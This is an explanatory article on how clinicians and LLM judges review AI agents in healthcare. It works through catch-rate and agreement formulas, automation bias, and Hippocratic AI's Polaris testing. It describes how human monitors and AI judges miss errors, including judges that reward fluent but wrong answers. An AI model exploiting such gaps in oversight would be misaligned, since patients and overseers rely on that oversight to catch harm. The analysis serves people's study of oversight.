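# Human review of AI agents in healthcare and health insurance: how it works and what it misses

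## What human review is meant to do, and how to measure it

Human review of AI agents in healthcare is the practice of having a clinician, or another trained person, check what an artificial intelligence system has written or done on a patient's behalf. These systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text and produce text in response to a prompt. Hospitals, telehealth companies and health insurers use them to question patients, draft replies to messages, renew prescriptions and recommend whether a health plan should pay for a treatment. The models make mistakes, and they write a wrong dose as fluently as a correct one. Human review is the usual safeguard against these mistakes.

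That safeguard is also common outside medicine. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems in 26 domains, and 74% of them relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). There is less evidence on whether the checking works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise coding agents, reports that existing research is largely conceptual argument and controlled experiments on artificial checking tasks, with little on how people oversee AI systems at work. How useful the review is depends on where in the process it happens and what fraction of the harmful output the reviewer stops.

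### From answering questions to taking actions

An AI agent works in a loop, whereas a question-answering system stops after producing text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into three repeating steps: planning how to make progress on the task, acting through the available tools, and observing the result. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions such as a database query or a sent message and feeds the results back. Developers can also install an approval checkpoint in the harness. The paper does not count a system without the loop as an agent, but the term is used more loosely in healthcare, where some systems called agents only draft or advise.

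*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sets out four levels. At L0, the model gives general information, such as an answer to "What is MRI?". At L1, it restructures existing records, for example by extracting the medication list from a discharge note. At L2, it makes a recommendation about a particular patient, such as whether an MRI is appropriate, but takes no action. At L3, a supervised agent assembles the earlier results, drafts the order for the scan and holds it in a queue until a clinician signs it off. Each level also has the problems of the levels below it. An L3 agent can invent a fact, as an L0 system can, and can also send a malformed command to the record system.

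The reviewer's job changes from L2 to L3. A clinician who accepts an L2 recommendation still has to write the order, which takes time and risks transcription errors. At L3 the order is already written, and the clinician can accept it with a click. This saves work but removes a point at which the clinician had to handle the content. Ye and colleagues list over-acceptance at sign-off among the unsolved problems of L3.

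Their scale stops at supervision, although they expect later systems to carry out some pre-approved, low-risk steps alone. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) includes a fully autonomous level, at which an agent runs the whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, and calls a human only for exceptions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead sorts systems by the user's role, from an operator who triggers each action to an observer who can read the logs and press an off switch. The role just before observer is the approver, whom the agent consults on consequential actions. The paper leaves open how to prevent "meaningless approvals" in that role.

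### Four places to put a person

Before release, clinicians can test the agent while no patient depends on it. They can use invented or past cases, or run the agent silently on live ones, with nobody acting on its output. This testing is good at exposing recurring failures before they hurt anyone, but it can easily miss rare ones. If an agent makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no such error. Passing a test also does not guarantee that the agent will behave the same way later. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, point out that the same input can produce different outputs and that updates can change a model's behaviour, so they suggest repeated runs and a locked version.

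Approval before action holds every message, order or denial until a person signs it off, which makes it the natural choice for actions that nobody can undo. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that oversight matters most before irreversible or high-consequence actions, and warns against adding it as a nominal final review. Approval cannot prevent errors that the reviewer overlooks, and it is particularly weak at catching things the agent left out, such as an allergy warning. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cautions that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something absent.

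Escalation lets the agent act alone on some cases and hand over the others when a preset rule is triggered or its confidence drops. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, ran a diagnostic agent five times on each simulated hospital case and scored how consistently it reached the same diagnosis. With a threshold of 0.90, the agent kept 49.4% of the cases, at 98.9% accuracy, and would have deferred the rest to clinicians. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), an experimental healthcare system whose agents check one another, requests for a human often came when confidence was high but the system rated the risk as high or critical. Escalation cannot catch an error if the agent reaches the same wrong answer on every run and the case triggers no rule.

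In retrospective review, a clinician reads all of the agent's recent work, or a sample of it, after the actions have taken effect. The clinician can spot a pattern, halt the agent and repair whatever is still repairable, but this may be too late for the patient in the file. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether a human must approve an action, which is a design choice, and whether anyone can undo it, which is a property of the action. For example, a pharmacy can cancel a wrong renewal before dispensing it, but not after the patient has taken the tablets. When the clinician reads only a sample, nobody looks at the other actions, and how large the sample should be is a practical question in live programmes such as Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals.

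Proposals for clinical agents tend to mix these arrangements. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* would let an agent monitor laboratory values and identify missing tests on its own. Other actions would require a clinician's confirmation or mandatory escalation, depending on their risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can approve every step of a long chain of actions. It recommends checkpoints that match the risk and reversibility of each action, and would relax them for agents that have demonstrated reliability. Relaxing them safely depends heavily on the quality of the review record. If reviewers approve everything, the log will show no corrections, which will look like evidence that the agent needs less review.

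### Counting the harm that gets through

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among many harmless ones. Two rates measure how well the person does this. The catch rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of harmful outputs shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the reviewer stops or changes unnecessarily. The catch rate depends on the reviewer's power to act as well as on what they notice, so a bad message that a nurse spots but cannot hold back counts as missed.

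For review before action, the harm that remains follows from four quantities:

**harm that gets through = actions × share harmful × (1 − share reviewed × catch rate)**

In an invented example, an agent performs 10,000 actions a week, and 1% of them, or 100, are harmful. If reviewers check every action and catch 30% of the harmful ones, 70 harmful actions still get through (10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 1 × 0.30)). At two minutes per action, the checking takes about 333 hours, which is more than eight people working full time. If the reviewers instead check a random 10% of actions before the agent carries them out, they need only about 33 hours, but 97 harmful actions get through (10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.30)). The figures in the table are also invented, though researchers have measured real catch rates, for instance among physicians editing AI-drafted replies to patients.

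| Invented arrangement | Reviewer hours a week | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every action, 30% catch rate | 333 | 30 | 70 |
| Review of a random 10%, 30% catch rate | 33 | 3 | 97 |
| Escalation of 10% of actions, including half of the harmful ones, 30% catch rate | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Review of every action, 80% catch rate | 333 | 80 | 20 |

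Full review and random sampling cost the same per harmful action stopped, about 11 hours. Escalation does better only if it picks its cases well, and for escalation the formula needs a small change: "share reviewed" becomes the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives the companion formula for the cases that nobody reviews:

**error rate among unreviewed cases = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors selected) ÷ (1 − share of cases reviewed)**

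A random 10% sample selects, on average, 10% of the errors, so the two brackets cancel and the unreviewed cases have the same error rate as before. The agent that Zhang and colleagues tested selected errors much better than chance. It got 52 of 551 cases wrong (9.4%). Their percentages imply that it deferred roughly half of the cases, and that those contained about 49 of the errors, or 94%, while the cases it kept contained about three. The formula gives an error rate of 9.4% × 0.058 ÷ 0.494, or about 1.1%, for the cases it kept. A clinician would still have to catch the 49 errors in the deferred cases.

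The amount of review needed depends heavily on how reliable that clinician is assumed to be. *READY or Not* (2026), which covers business agents in general, has the deployer declare the success rate of human review. Lowering that rate from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 policies examined sent every case to a human, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

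Measuring review also means counting false alarms and workload. If the reviewers in the invented example also stop 5% of the 9,900 harmless actions, they make 495 needless interventions alongside 30 useful ones, and some of those 495 will delay care that a patient needed. The estimate of two minutes per action may also be too low. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that pace, the full review would take 750 hours a week.

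### Why the catch rate moves

The catch rate varies, although the formula treats it as a constant. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

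*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the product did not exist, the results show how people respond to supposed AI advice and do not transfer directly to any hospital, but they suggest that seniority does not solve the problem.

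In that experiment, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. A reviewer of a reasonably good agent sees errors far less often. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a prevalence effect: people who seldom see a positive case answer "negative" more readily and miss more of the positives. A catch rate measured in a test with many errors therefore probably overstates the share of errors the same reviewers would catch in routine work. Two reviewers who each catch 30% of errors would together catch 51% if their misses were independent, but people who review the same stream of cases tend to miss the same errors, which reduces the gain from adding a second reviewer.

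A high volume of approval requests weakens scrutiny further. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated requests can turn review into a reflex. They recommend a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the organisation must slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add staff. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the end result as oversight that is "procedural rather than substantive".

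### Agreement is a different quantity

Studies of AI output often report how far people agree, partly because agreement is much easier to collect than a catch rate. Inter-rater agreement is how often two reviewers reach the same judgement on the same case. The raw percentage can mislead, since two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

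**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 cases as harmful and agree on 90 of the 100. By chance they would both flag 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases and both pass 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The reviewers flagged the same five cases, and each flagged another five that the other passed. Kappa is modest because they agreed on only five of the 15 cases that either of them flagged.

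Kappa also depends on how often reviewers flag cases. If each reviewer had flagged half of the cases, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Ye and colleagues caution that kappa can look low despite high raw agreement when one category dominates, so it helps to see both. Zhang and colleagues compared a language model's grading with the consensus of physicians on 181 cases. They reported raw agreement of 92.3%, along with two figures meant to correct for lopsided categories, 0.898 and 0.845.

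None of these figures is a catch rate. A reviewer who approves everything agrees with the agent 100% of the time and catches nothing. In the invented example, where 99% of actions are harmless, that reviewer would be right 99% of the time. McKinney and colleagues point out that if 5% of notes document a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case. Two reviewers who approve everything also agree perfectly with each other. A low override rate could equally mean that the agent is excellent or that the reviewer is exhausted.

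An organisation that uses retrospective review to estimate how often its agent does harm will also get too low a figure if reviewers miss harmful actions. A random sample of 1,000 actions from the invented agent contains about ten harmful ones. Reviewers with a 30% catch rate find about three and report a harm rate of 0.3%, when the true rate is 1%.

To measure a catch rate, an organisation must know independently which outputs were harmful. Reid and colleagues recommend seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the approval queue to see whether reviewers find them. For real past cases, they suggest giving experts ample time to determine the right answer, then comparing it with what reviewers caught under normal load. Reference answers can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the agent consistently diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of small fatty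 pouches on the colon, in line with the radiology report. The coding system had no separate code for that condition, so the reference label was diverticulitis. A reviewer who changed the agent's diagnosis to match the label would have been credited with catching an error.

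## Thousands of nurses and physicians testing a patient-calling agent before release

When an agent phones patients, a nurse can't approve each sentence before the patient hears it, as she could with a drafted message. Safety therefore depends mostly on testing before release, escalation during the call and review of transcripts afterwards. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a 2025 preprint, describes pre-release testing on an unusual scale, in which 6,234 US-licensed clinicians evaluated more than 307,000 calls.

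The agent belongs to Hippocratic AI, a Californian company that sells voice agents to hospitals, insurers and drug companies. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, presents the study as the company's own work in a post of the same title. The company built the agent, designed the test and hired the testers. The agent explains care instructions, follows up with patients and handles administrative tasks, but does not diagnose. One language model conducts the conversation while specialist models check details such as drug doses and laboratory values. Bhimani says over 95% of patient calls run on "auto-pilot", so the quality of the earlier testing matters a great deal.

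### What happened on a test call

The testers were 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians. They averaged 11.5 years of work in clinical care and about 49 calls each. *Polaris* (Mukherjee and Gamble, 2024) describes an earlier round of the company's testing. Staff checked each clinician's licence against public databases, then gave the clinician a fictional patient's background and medical history. The agent received the same history, more clinical detail and a list of objectives for the call. The clinician played the patient, then answered questions about the agent's medical safety, knowledge and bedside manner.

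In one of their example calls, a patient mentions taking three tablets of "Benadodril", which does not exist. The agent has to work out whether the patient means Benadryl, an allergy medicine, or benazepril, a blood pressure drug, then check that the drug is safe with the patient's conditions and that three tablets do not exceed the daily maximum. Mukherjee and Gamble said that the next round would need at least 5,000 nurses and 500 physicians. The company met the target for nurses but recruited only about half the physicians.

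The RWE-LLM method has four stages: pre-implementation, tiered review, resolution and continuous monitoring. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, a paper from Hippocratic AI (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), testers flagged anything that seemed unsafe. Specially trained nurses on the company's internal team then decided whether each flag was clinically valid and how serious the error was. Emergency and primary care physicians adjudicated the complex cases. The company's *Built For Trust* lists five grades: correct, wrong but harmless, minor harm, severe harm and fatal. These are judgements about what could have happened, because the testers were not taking the drugs.

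In the resolution stage, the company changed the system to address the errors. The clinicians' labels also helped train the models that check the agent's work. According to Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, the company added models to the last version in the study that recheck laboratory values, medications and decisions to escalate. To monitor the agent, LLM judges trained on clinicians' labels score every call, and reviewers search transcripts, escalation logs and incident reports for rare errors.

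The preprint's abstract describes this testing as "resource-intensive" but doesn't state how many hours it took. Live calls lasted 5.5 minutes on average with the early versions and 9.5 minutes with Polaris 3.0. If test calls were about as long, the clinicians spent about 28,000 to 49,000 hours on the phone, not counting the time spent reviewing flags.

### Error rates by version

The company tested a prototype and three numbered versions of Polaris, its family of models. Its two published accounts of the results match for the later versions but differ for Polaris 1.0.

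| Version and source | Correct advice | Potential minor harm | Potential severe harm | Potential death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, RWE-LLM preprint | about 80% | not given | not given | not given |
| Polaris 1.0, RWE-LLM preprint | 96.79% | 1.32% | 0.06% | not given |
| Polaris 1.0, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues | 93.23% | 1.83% | 0.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2.0, both | 98.75% | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.00% (2026 paper only) |
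| Polaris 3.0, both | 99.38% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% (2026 paper only) |
| Polaris 4.0, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues | 99.90% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Human clinicians, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues | 81.16% | 4.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The preprint and the 2026 paper give different figures for Polaris 1.0, so whether potentially severe errors became more or less common in Polaris 2.0 depends on which figures are used. The rate rose from 0.06% to 0.10% by the preprint's figures but fell by two thirds by the later ones. The 2026 paper also revises the size of the study to 6,527 clinicians and 306,965 interactions. Its text gives the final version's accuracy as 99.58%, but its table gives 99.38% for Polaris 3.0.

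The abstract gives only the total number of calls, not the number for each version, but the confidence intervals in the 2026 paper can be used to estimate those numbers roughly. An early version had a minor-harm rate of 1.89%, with an interval from 1.67% to 2.14%, which implies about 13,000 observations. The final version's intervals imply about 60,000. An observation may not be a whole call, however. *Built For Trust* describes clinicians scoring every response, and a ten-minute call contains many responses, so the chance of an error somewhere in a call could be well above the reported rate.

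The human row is hard to interpret, although it appears to favor the agent. The table omits the number of calls the human clinicians made. If they made 300, a severe-harm rate as high as 1% could still have produced no severe errors. The comparison also depends heavily on what the company counts as incorrect, because most of the humans' wrong answers (14.72% of the total) were graded harmless.

### From test calls to patients

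The phrase "real-world" in the study's title is easy to misread, since the company's chief executive, quoted in the Polaris 3.0 announcement, describes the calls as "test calls". The review *Large Language Models in Healthcare and Medical Applications* credits the framework with safety validation "in live environments".

Suppose, generously, that test calls resemble live ones perfectly and that testers notice everything. Even then, a sample with no severe errors does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no such error in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple upper limit:

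**highest rate compatible with zero errors ≈ 3 ÷ number of calls**

For 60,000 calls, the limit is 1 in 20,000. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues report more than 10 million real patient calls, and an error rate at that limit would mean about 500 calls with potentially severe errors. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million calls without such an error, about ten times as many calls as in the whole study, and the company would have to repeat the testing after any update that changed the agent's behaviour.

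Testers miss some errors. If they recognised only 30% of severe errors, as in the invented example earlier, the upper limit would rise to about 1 in 6,000. The tiers of review cannot correct for this because, in the published description, the in-house nurses and the physicians review only flagged calls. They can dismiss a false alarm or change a grade, but they never see an error that the tester missed. They may also disagree about severity, as clinicians who grade AI output often do.

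Testing probably became harder as the agent improved. The share of wrong answers fell from about 20% with the prototype to 0.62%, or about one in 160, with Polaris 3.0, so a clinician who made 49 calls to that version had a good chance of never encountering an error. People who rarely see errors tend to miss more of them. Some of the apparent improvement could come from less alert testers, though this seems unlikely to explain most of it.

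The testers also differed from real patients. A nurse who plays a patient knows how to pronounce the drug and which details matter. She is not breathless, frightened or hard of hearing, and she will not act on the answer. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues accept much of this. They write that realistic conditions expose safety breakdowns that scripted tests may not, such as software hearing the Spanish "sí" as the letter C. They also cite a study in which a commercial speech recogniser got 86% of words wrong when patients said fewer than five words, compared with 37% for longer utterances.

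The company's own record suggests the gap is real. Polaris 2.0 scored 98.75% for correct advice, but when Hippocratic AI announced Polaris 3.0, it listed error rates for the earlier version of 16.3% in clarifying unclear speech and 9.3% in handling background noise. It said the improvements in Polaris 3.0 came from observing more than 1.85 million live patient calls. These are technical measures, and most such errors may have done no harm, but if the agent mishears a patient's dose, it can give advice that is correct for the wrong dose.

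Those 1.85 million calls also complicate the idea of testing before release, because Polaris 1.0 and 2.0 made them. Patients were already talking to versions with measurable rates of potentially severe error. At the preprint's rates of 0.06% and 0.10%, that many calls would contain between about 1,100 and 1,850 such errors. The real number could be far lower, because testers may have pushed the agent harder than patients do, or the company may have fixed the errors before it released each version. In either case, the published rate is not the rate patients faced, and the same doubt applies to the 0.00% for Polaris 3.0.

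Another difficulty is that the developer's own staff graded the severity of errors in a product it sells. The developer also used testers' findings to improve the agent, as it should, but this tunes the agent to the kinds of calls testers make. A better score on the next round of similar calls may therefore overstate the improvement for everyone else.

The company's main answer is that medical benchmarks, the usual alternative, are much worse. They ask a model hundreds of clean written questions, whereas the clinicians held hundreds of thousands of spoken conversations with the agent and judged what it said. This is a good argument against benchmarks. A perfect score on 300 questions cannot rule out a 1% rate of dangerous answers, and written questions don't test whether the agent mishears drug names. By the later paper's figures, the testing also found about 43 errors that could have caused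 severe harm, and another six or seven that could have killed someone, in roughly 13,000 observations of an early version. Finding these errors in calls with actors is far better than finding them in calls with patients, but the testing doesn't show how often the released agent harms people.

### What live use has shown

For Polaris 4.0, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues report that 99.9% of live calls had no errors and that the errors in the remaining 0.1% were harmless. Licensed physicians and nurses made the assessments, and the paper describes retrospective audits of patient calls. Live calls are better evidence than test calls if clinicians reread enough of them. The paper gives precise figures for its audit of form filling, in which people rechecked every field in a random 2.5% of calls and corrected 0.117% of fields in one period and 0.17% in another. If clinicians had checked the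 same fraction of 10 million calls for dangerous advice and found none, the true rate could still be about 1 in 83,000, or 120 of the 10 million calls.

Staff can correct some errors after the call. The agent told 0.13% of patients about appointments that did not match the scheduling system, and checking software caught these errors within minutes, early enough for staff to phone back. Wrong advice about a dose is harder to correct in time, because the patient may take the tablets as soon as the call ends.

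The share of connected calls that needed an immediate transfer to a human or review within 24 hours fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. The company attributes the fall to better specialist models that make fewer unnecessary referrals, but the share would also fall if the agent had begun to overlook sick patients. To tell which happened, someone has to examine calls that the agent did not escalate. The company reports that escalation errors also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%, but this is based on its own assessment.

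Other results from live use mostly measure whether patients engage. WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, used the agent for nearly two million conversations over 13 months. In its colonoscopy pilot, 30.8% of 1,627 patients completed full conversations, and the average score for willingness to recommend the service was 8.65 out of 10. Hippocratic AI reports that the insurer EmblemHealth reached more than 16,000 members in 24 hours during a heat wave, identified 10% as needing further help and received a satisfaction score of 9.02. Patients often cannot tell whether the advice was right, even when they can judge whether a call was kind and clear.

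A five-grade scale for advice can also miss failures that patients do notice. In NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Hippocratic AI’s Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, the chief executive says the technology did not give families the emotional support they needed in a hospice-related use. The company now excludes hospice care. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional scene, based on nurses' experiences, in which a patient throws a shoe at a screen-based "AI nurse" that cannot understand his accent. The scene names no product and provides no data, but a nurse reading from a patient history would struggle to imitate such a patient.

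In an April release, Hippocratic AI (2026) advertised "0.00% severe harm events" alongside more than 180 million patient interactions. The company counts interactions separately from calls, and it did not state in the release that the percentage covers all of those interactions. If the percentage does cover them all, a rate that rounds to 0.00% could still include almost 9,000 severe harm events. By August, the company put the total above 250 million.

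No independent evaluation of the agent's error rate has turned up. Anyone who attempts one will also have to keep up with new versions. *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026) reported a new generation in November 2026, three generations after the last version in the preprint.

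## How far clinicians agree when they grade AI output

Hippocratic AI's published error rates depend on clinicians' judgements about which answers were wrong and how much harm those answers could have done. Clinicians often judge the same answer differently, so an error rate partly reflects who did the grading. A reviewer may also approve a message that a colleague would have stopped.

### Small panels and missing details

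*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people graded language model output. Most studies had 20 or fewer evaluators and graded 100 or fewer outputs. The panels were smallest in clinical decision support, one of the riskiest areas, where software suggests diagnoses or treatments. Those studies had a median of two evaluators and 22 outputs. If evaluators find no harmful answers among 22, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 13%.

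Many of the studies also left out details needed to interpret the grades. In 80 studies (56%), the researchers did not state whether evaluators knew which answers came from a model. Researchers reported hiding this information in 41 studies and not hiding it in 20. Tam and colleagues could not tell whether evaluators had received adequate training, and counted only five studies that used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance.

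QUEST is a proposed procedure in which evaluators grade the quality of an answer's information, whether it shows understanding of the question and sound reasoning, how it is expressed, whether it could cause harm, and how far they trust it. For clinical uses, the recommended minimum is 130 outputs and six evaluators. The evaluators grade the outputs, discuss their disagreements, revise the guidelines and grade again until they reach a target such as a kappa of 0.7. This is a good way to clear up misunderstandings about the task, but a kappa reached after several rounds of discussion probably overstates how well clinicians would agree if they graded alone, as most reviewers of live agents do.

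Studies published since then have similar weaknesses. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025. They counted 47 panels with five or fewer members, including 22 with only one or two. In 51 studies, every evaluator was a clinician from the same specialty. Only 12 studies asked evaluators whether an answer could cause harm. Most of this research therefore measures whether clinicians consider an answer accurate, complete or clear, and shows little about whether they would catch a dangerous one.

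### HealthBench and its 262 physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of how models respond in conversations about health, used a much larger panel of 262 physicians. They did not give each response an overall mark. They wrote criteria for what a response should and should not contain, and gave each criterion a weight. A grader then decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is a fraction:

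**score = points from the criteria met ÷ highest possible points**

In an invented example, a patient reports a fever three days after surgery. A response earns eight points for telling the patient to call the surgical team that day, five for asking about the wound and three for using plain language. It loses nine points if it suggests taking leftover antibiotics. A plainly worded response that tells the patient to call but does not ask about the wound scores 11 out of 16, or 69%. If it also suggests the antibiotics, it scores 2 out of 16, or 13%.

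Detailed criteria leave less to the grader's taste, but the grader still has to interpret them. Suppose the response had told the patient to "contact your care team if this continues". One physician might accept this as advice to call that day, while another might not. The first would score the response at 69% and the second at 19%, although they disagree about only one criterion.

Physicians often disagreed about whether an AI response met a HealthBench criterion. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement between physicians ranged from 0.569 to 0.730 in macro F1. This measure scores agreement on "met" and "not met" separately, then averages the two, so that a grader cannot do well just by choosing the more common answer. If each physician marked half of the criteria as met, these figures would equal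 raw agreement of 57% to 73%, compared with 50% for coin tosses, and the kappas would be 0.14 and 0.46.

The model that graded responses agreed with physicians at 0.572 to 0.706, almost the same range. Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite a similar result from MedHELM, a set of medical tests for language models that involved 49 clinicians. Measured by intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, clinicians' scores agreed with each other at 0.43, and scores from a jury of language models agreed with clinicians' scores at 0.47. A newer test, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), uses real clinician chats, so the agreement figures for the original test may not apply to it.

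### Why clinicians disagree

Some disagreement comes from the grading form. Yang and colleagues found studies in which evaluators interpreted the same criterion differently, had trouble telling adjacent ratings apart or had received too little training. Five studies didn't define the qualities they measured. "Usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others. If a form lists "mostly safe" and "somewhat safe" without defining either, two clinicians with the same opinion of an answer can choose different ratings.

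Clinicians also differ in how they practise. If an agent tells a patient to keep taking aspirin before an operation, a cardiologist worried about clots may approve, while a surgeon worried about bleeding may not. A panel from one specialty might agree more often, but Yang and colleagues warn that it may also share that specialty's bias. High agreement within such a panel is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than the same level of agreement across specialties.

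The grader may also have too little information about the patient. Ibuprofen is reasonable advice for many people in pain but can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. If the transcript does not mention the patient's kidneys, two graders can read it correctly and still disagree. One may assume the kidneys are healthy, while the other marks the answer down because the agent did not ask. Giving graders the medical record would remove some of this disagreement, but each judgement would take longer.

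Severity is even harder to agree on, because it depends on what happens after the error. If an agent doesn't tell a patient not to drive after sedation, two physicians may agree that this is an error but rate it differently. One calls it minor because the discharge nurse will give the warning, and the other calls it severe because the patient could leave before the nurse does so. An organisation that counts only severe errors would get a different total from each physician.

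Better definitions and training can fix problems with the grading form, and access to the patient's record can supply missing facts, but none of these can settle a real disagreement over treatment or acceptable risk. An adjudicator can still choose a final label, though a data set that keeps only that label hides the disagreement. Such disagreements matter wherever a second clinician's review serves as a safeguard, as in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, because the second clinician may change the verdict without being more likely to be right.

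### Language models as graders

Clinicians are expensive, and an agent can produce more text in a day than a panel of them can read in a month. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Tam and colleagues called suggestions to do this "problematic" in 2024, but the practice has become more common since. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, identified 134 healthcare studies that used such judges: seven from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

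The judges often agreed with experts. Raw agreement ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies that reported it, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies that reported it, with a median of 0.78. These figures are good by the standards of clinicians who grade each other's work, but they come from a small part of the literature, and developers whose judge agrees poorly with experts have little reason to publish the result.

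Li, Akhtar and colleagues examined 49 studies of AI judges and found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, such as checking whether a note contains the required information, but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex clinical reasoning. In 13 of the studies, no human checked the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three human validators. None of the 49 tested whether the judge could distinguish minor errors from life-threatening ones.

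High average agreement can also hide failures on difficult cases. Li, Li and colleagues describe a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 judged medical concepts. Its agreement with human annotators (kappa) was 0.78 on the original concepts but 0.24 on altered ones. They also report judges that rewarded fluent writing despite factual mistakes, and judges that invented flaws in the answers they were grading. Safety reviewers need to catch the confident, well-written errors that these judges tend to pass.

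### A judge for questions about surgery

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more informative studies because it tested a judge on real conversations. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients at two Mayo Clinic sites had 1,285 interactions with a virtual assistant about preparing for and recovering from surgery. Two physicians from a pool of three classified each interaction independently, then discussed any disagreement, with the third joining when necessary.

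The physicians first decided whether the question was within the assistant's scope. For questions within scope, they judged whether the answer was accurate, relevant and safe. For the others, such as questions about insurance, they judged whether the assistant had properly declined to answer or redirected the patient. These decisions produced four categories. The judge followed the same steps, with access to the patient's question, the assistant's answer, the type of surgery and approved clinical guidance. The team had refined the judge's instructions on 132 simulated questions and did not change them during the test.

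The judge chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of interactions, with a kappa of 0.852. Physicians considered 357 of the assistant's responses incorrect, including some that were incomplete or needlessly referred people to emergency services. The judge flagged 322 of the 357 (90.2%) and missed the other 35. It also flagged 50 of the 928 responses that physicians considered correct (5.4%).

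Collaco and colleagues examined those 50 false alarms. In half of them, the judge marked the answer as too general for the patient's question. In another ten, it faulted generic or overcautious emergency advice that the physicians had accepted. The judge may have been right to be stricter in some of these cases. The article has no similar analysis of the 35 incorrect responses that the judge passed, although those matter more for safety. The count of 35 also doesn't separate minor errors, such as a vague sentence about bruising, from serious ones, such as a missed sign of infection.

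The judge's mistakes partly cancelled out in the overall score. Physicians rated 72.2% of the assistant's responses correct, and the judge rated 71.1% correct. A hospital could reasonably use such a judge to track whether the assistant is improving from month to month, provided that its two kinds of mistake stay in balance. A hospital that wants to find the patients who received bad advice needs the catch rate, because the overall score can be accurate even when the judge misses bad responses.

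### BehvJudge and planted hazards

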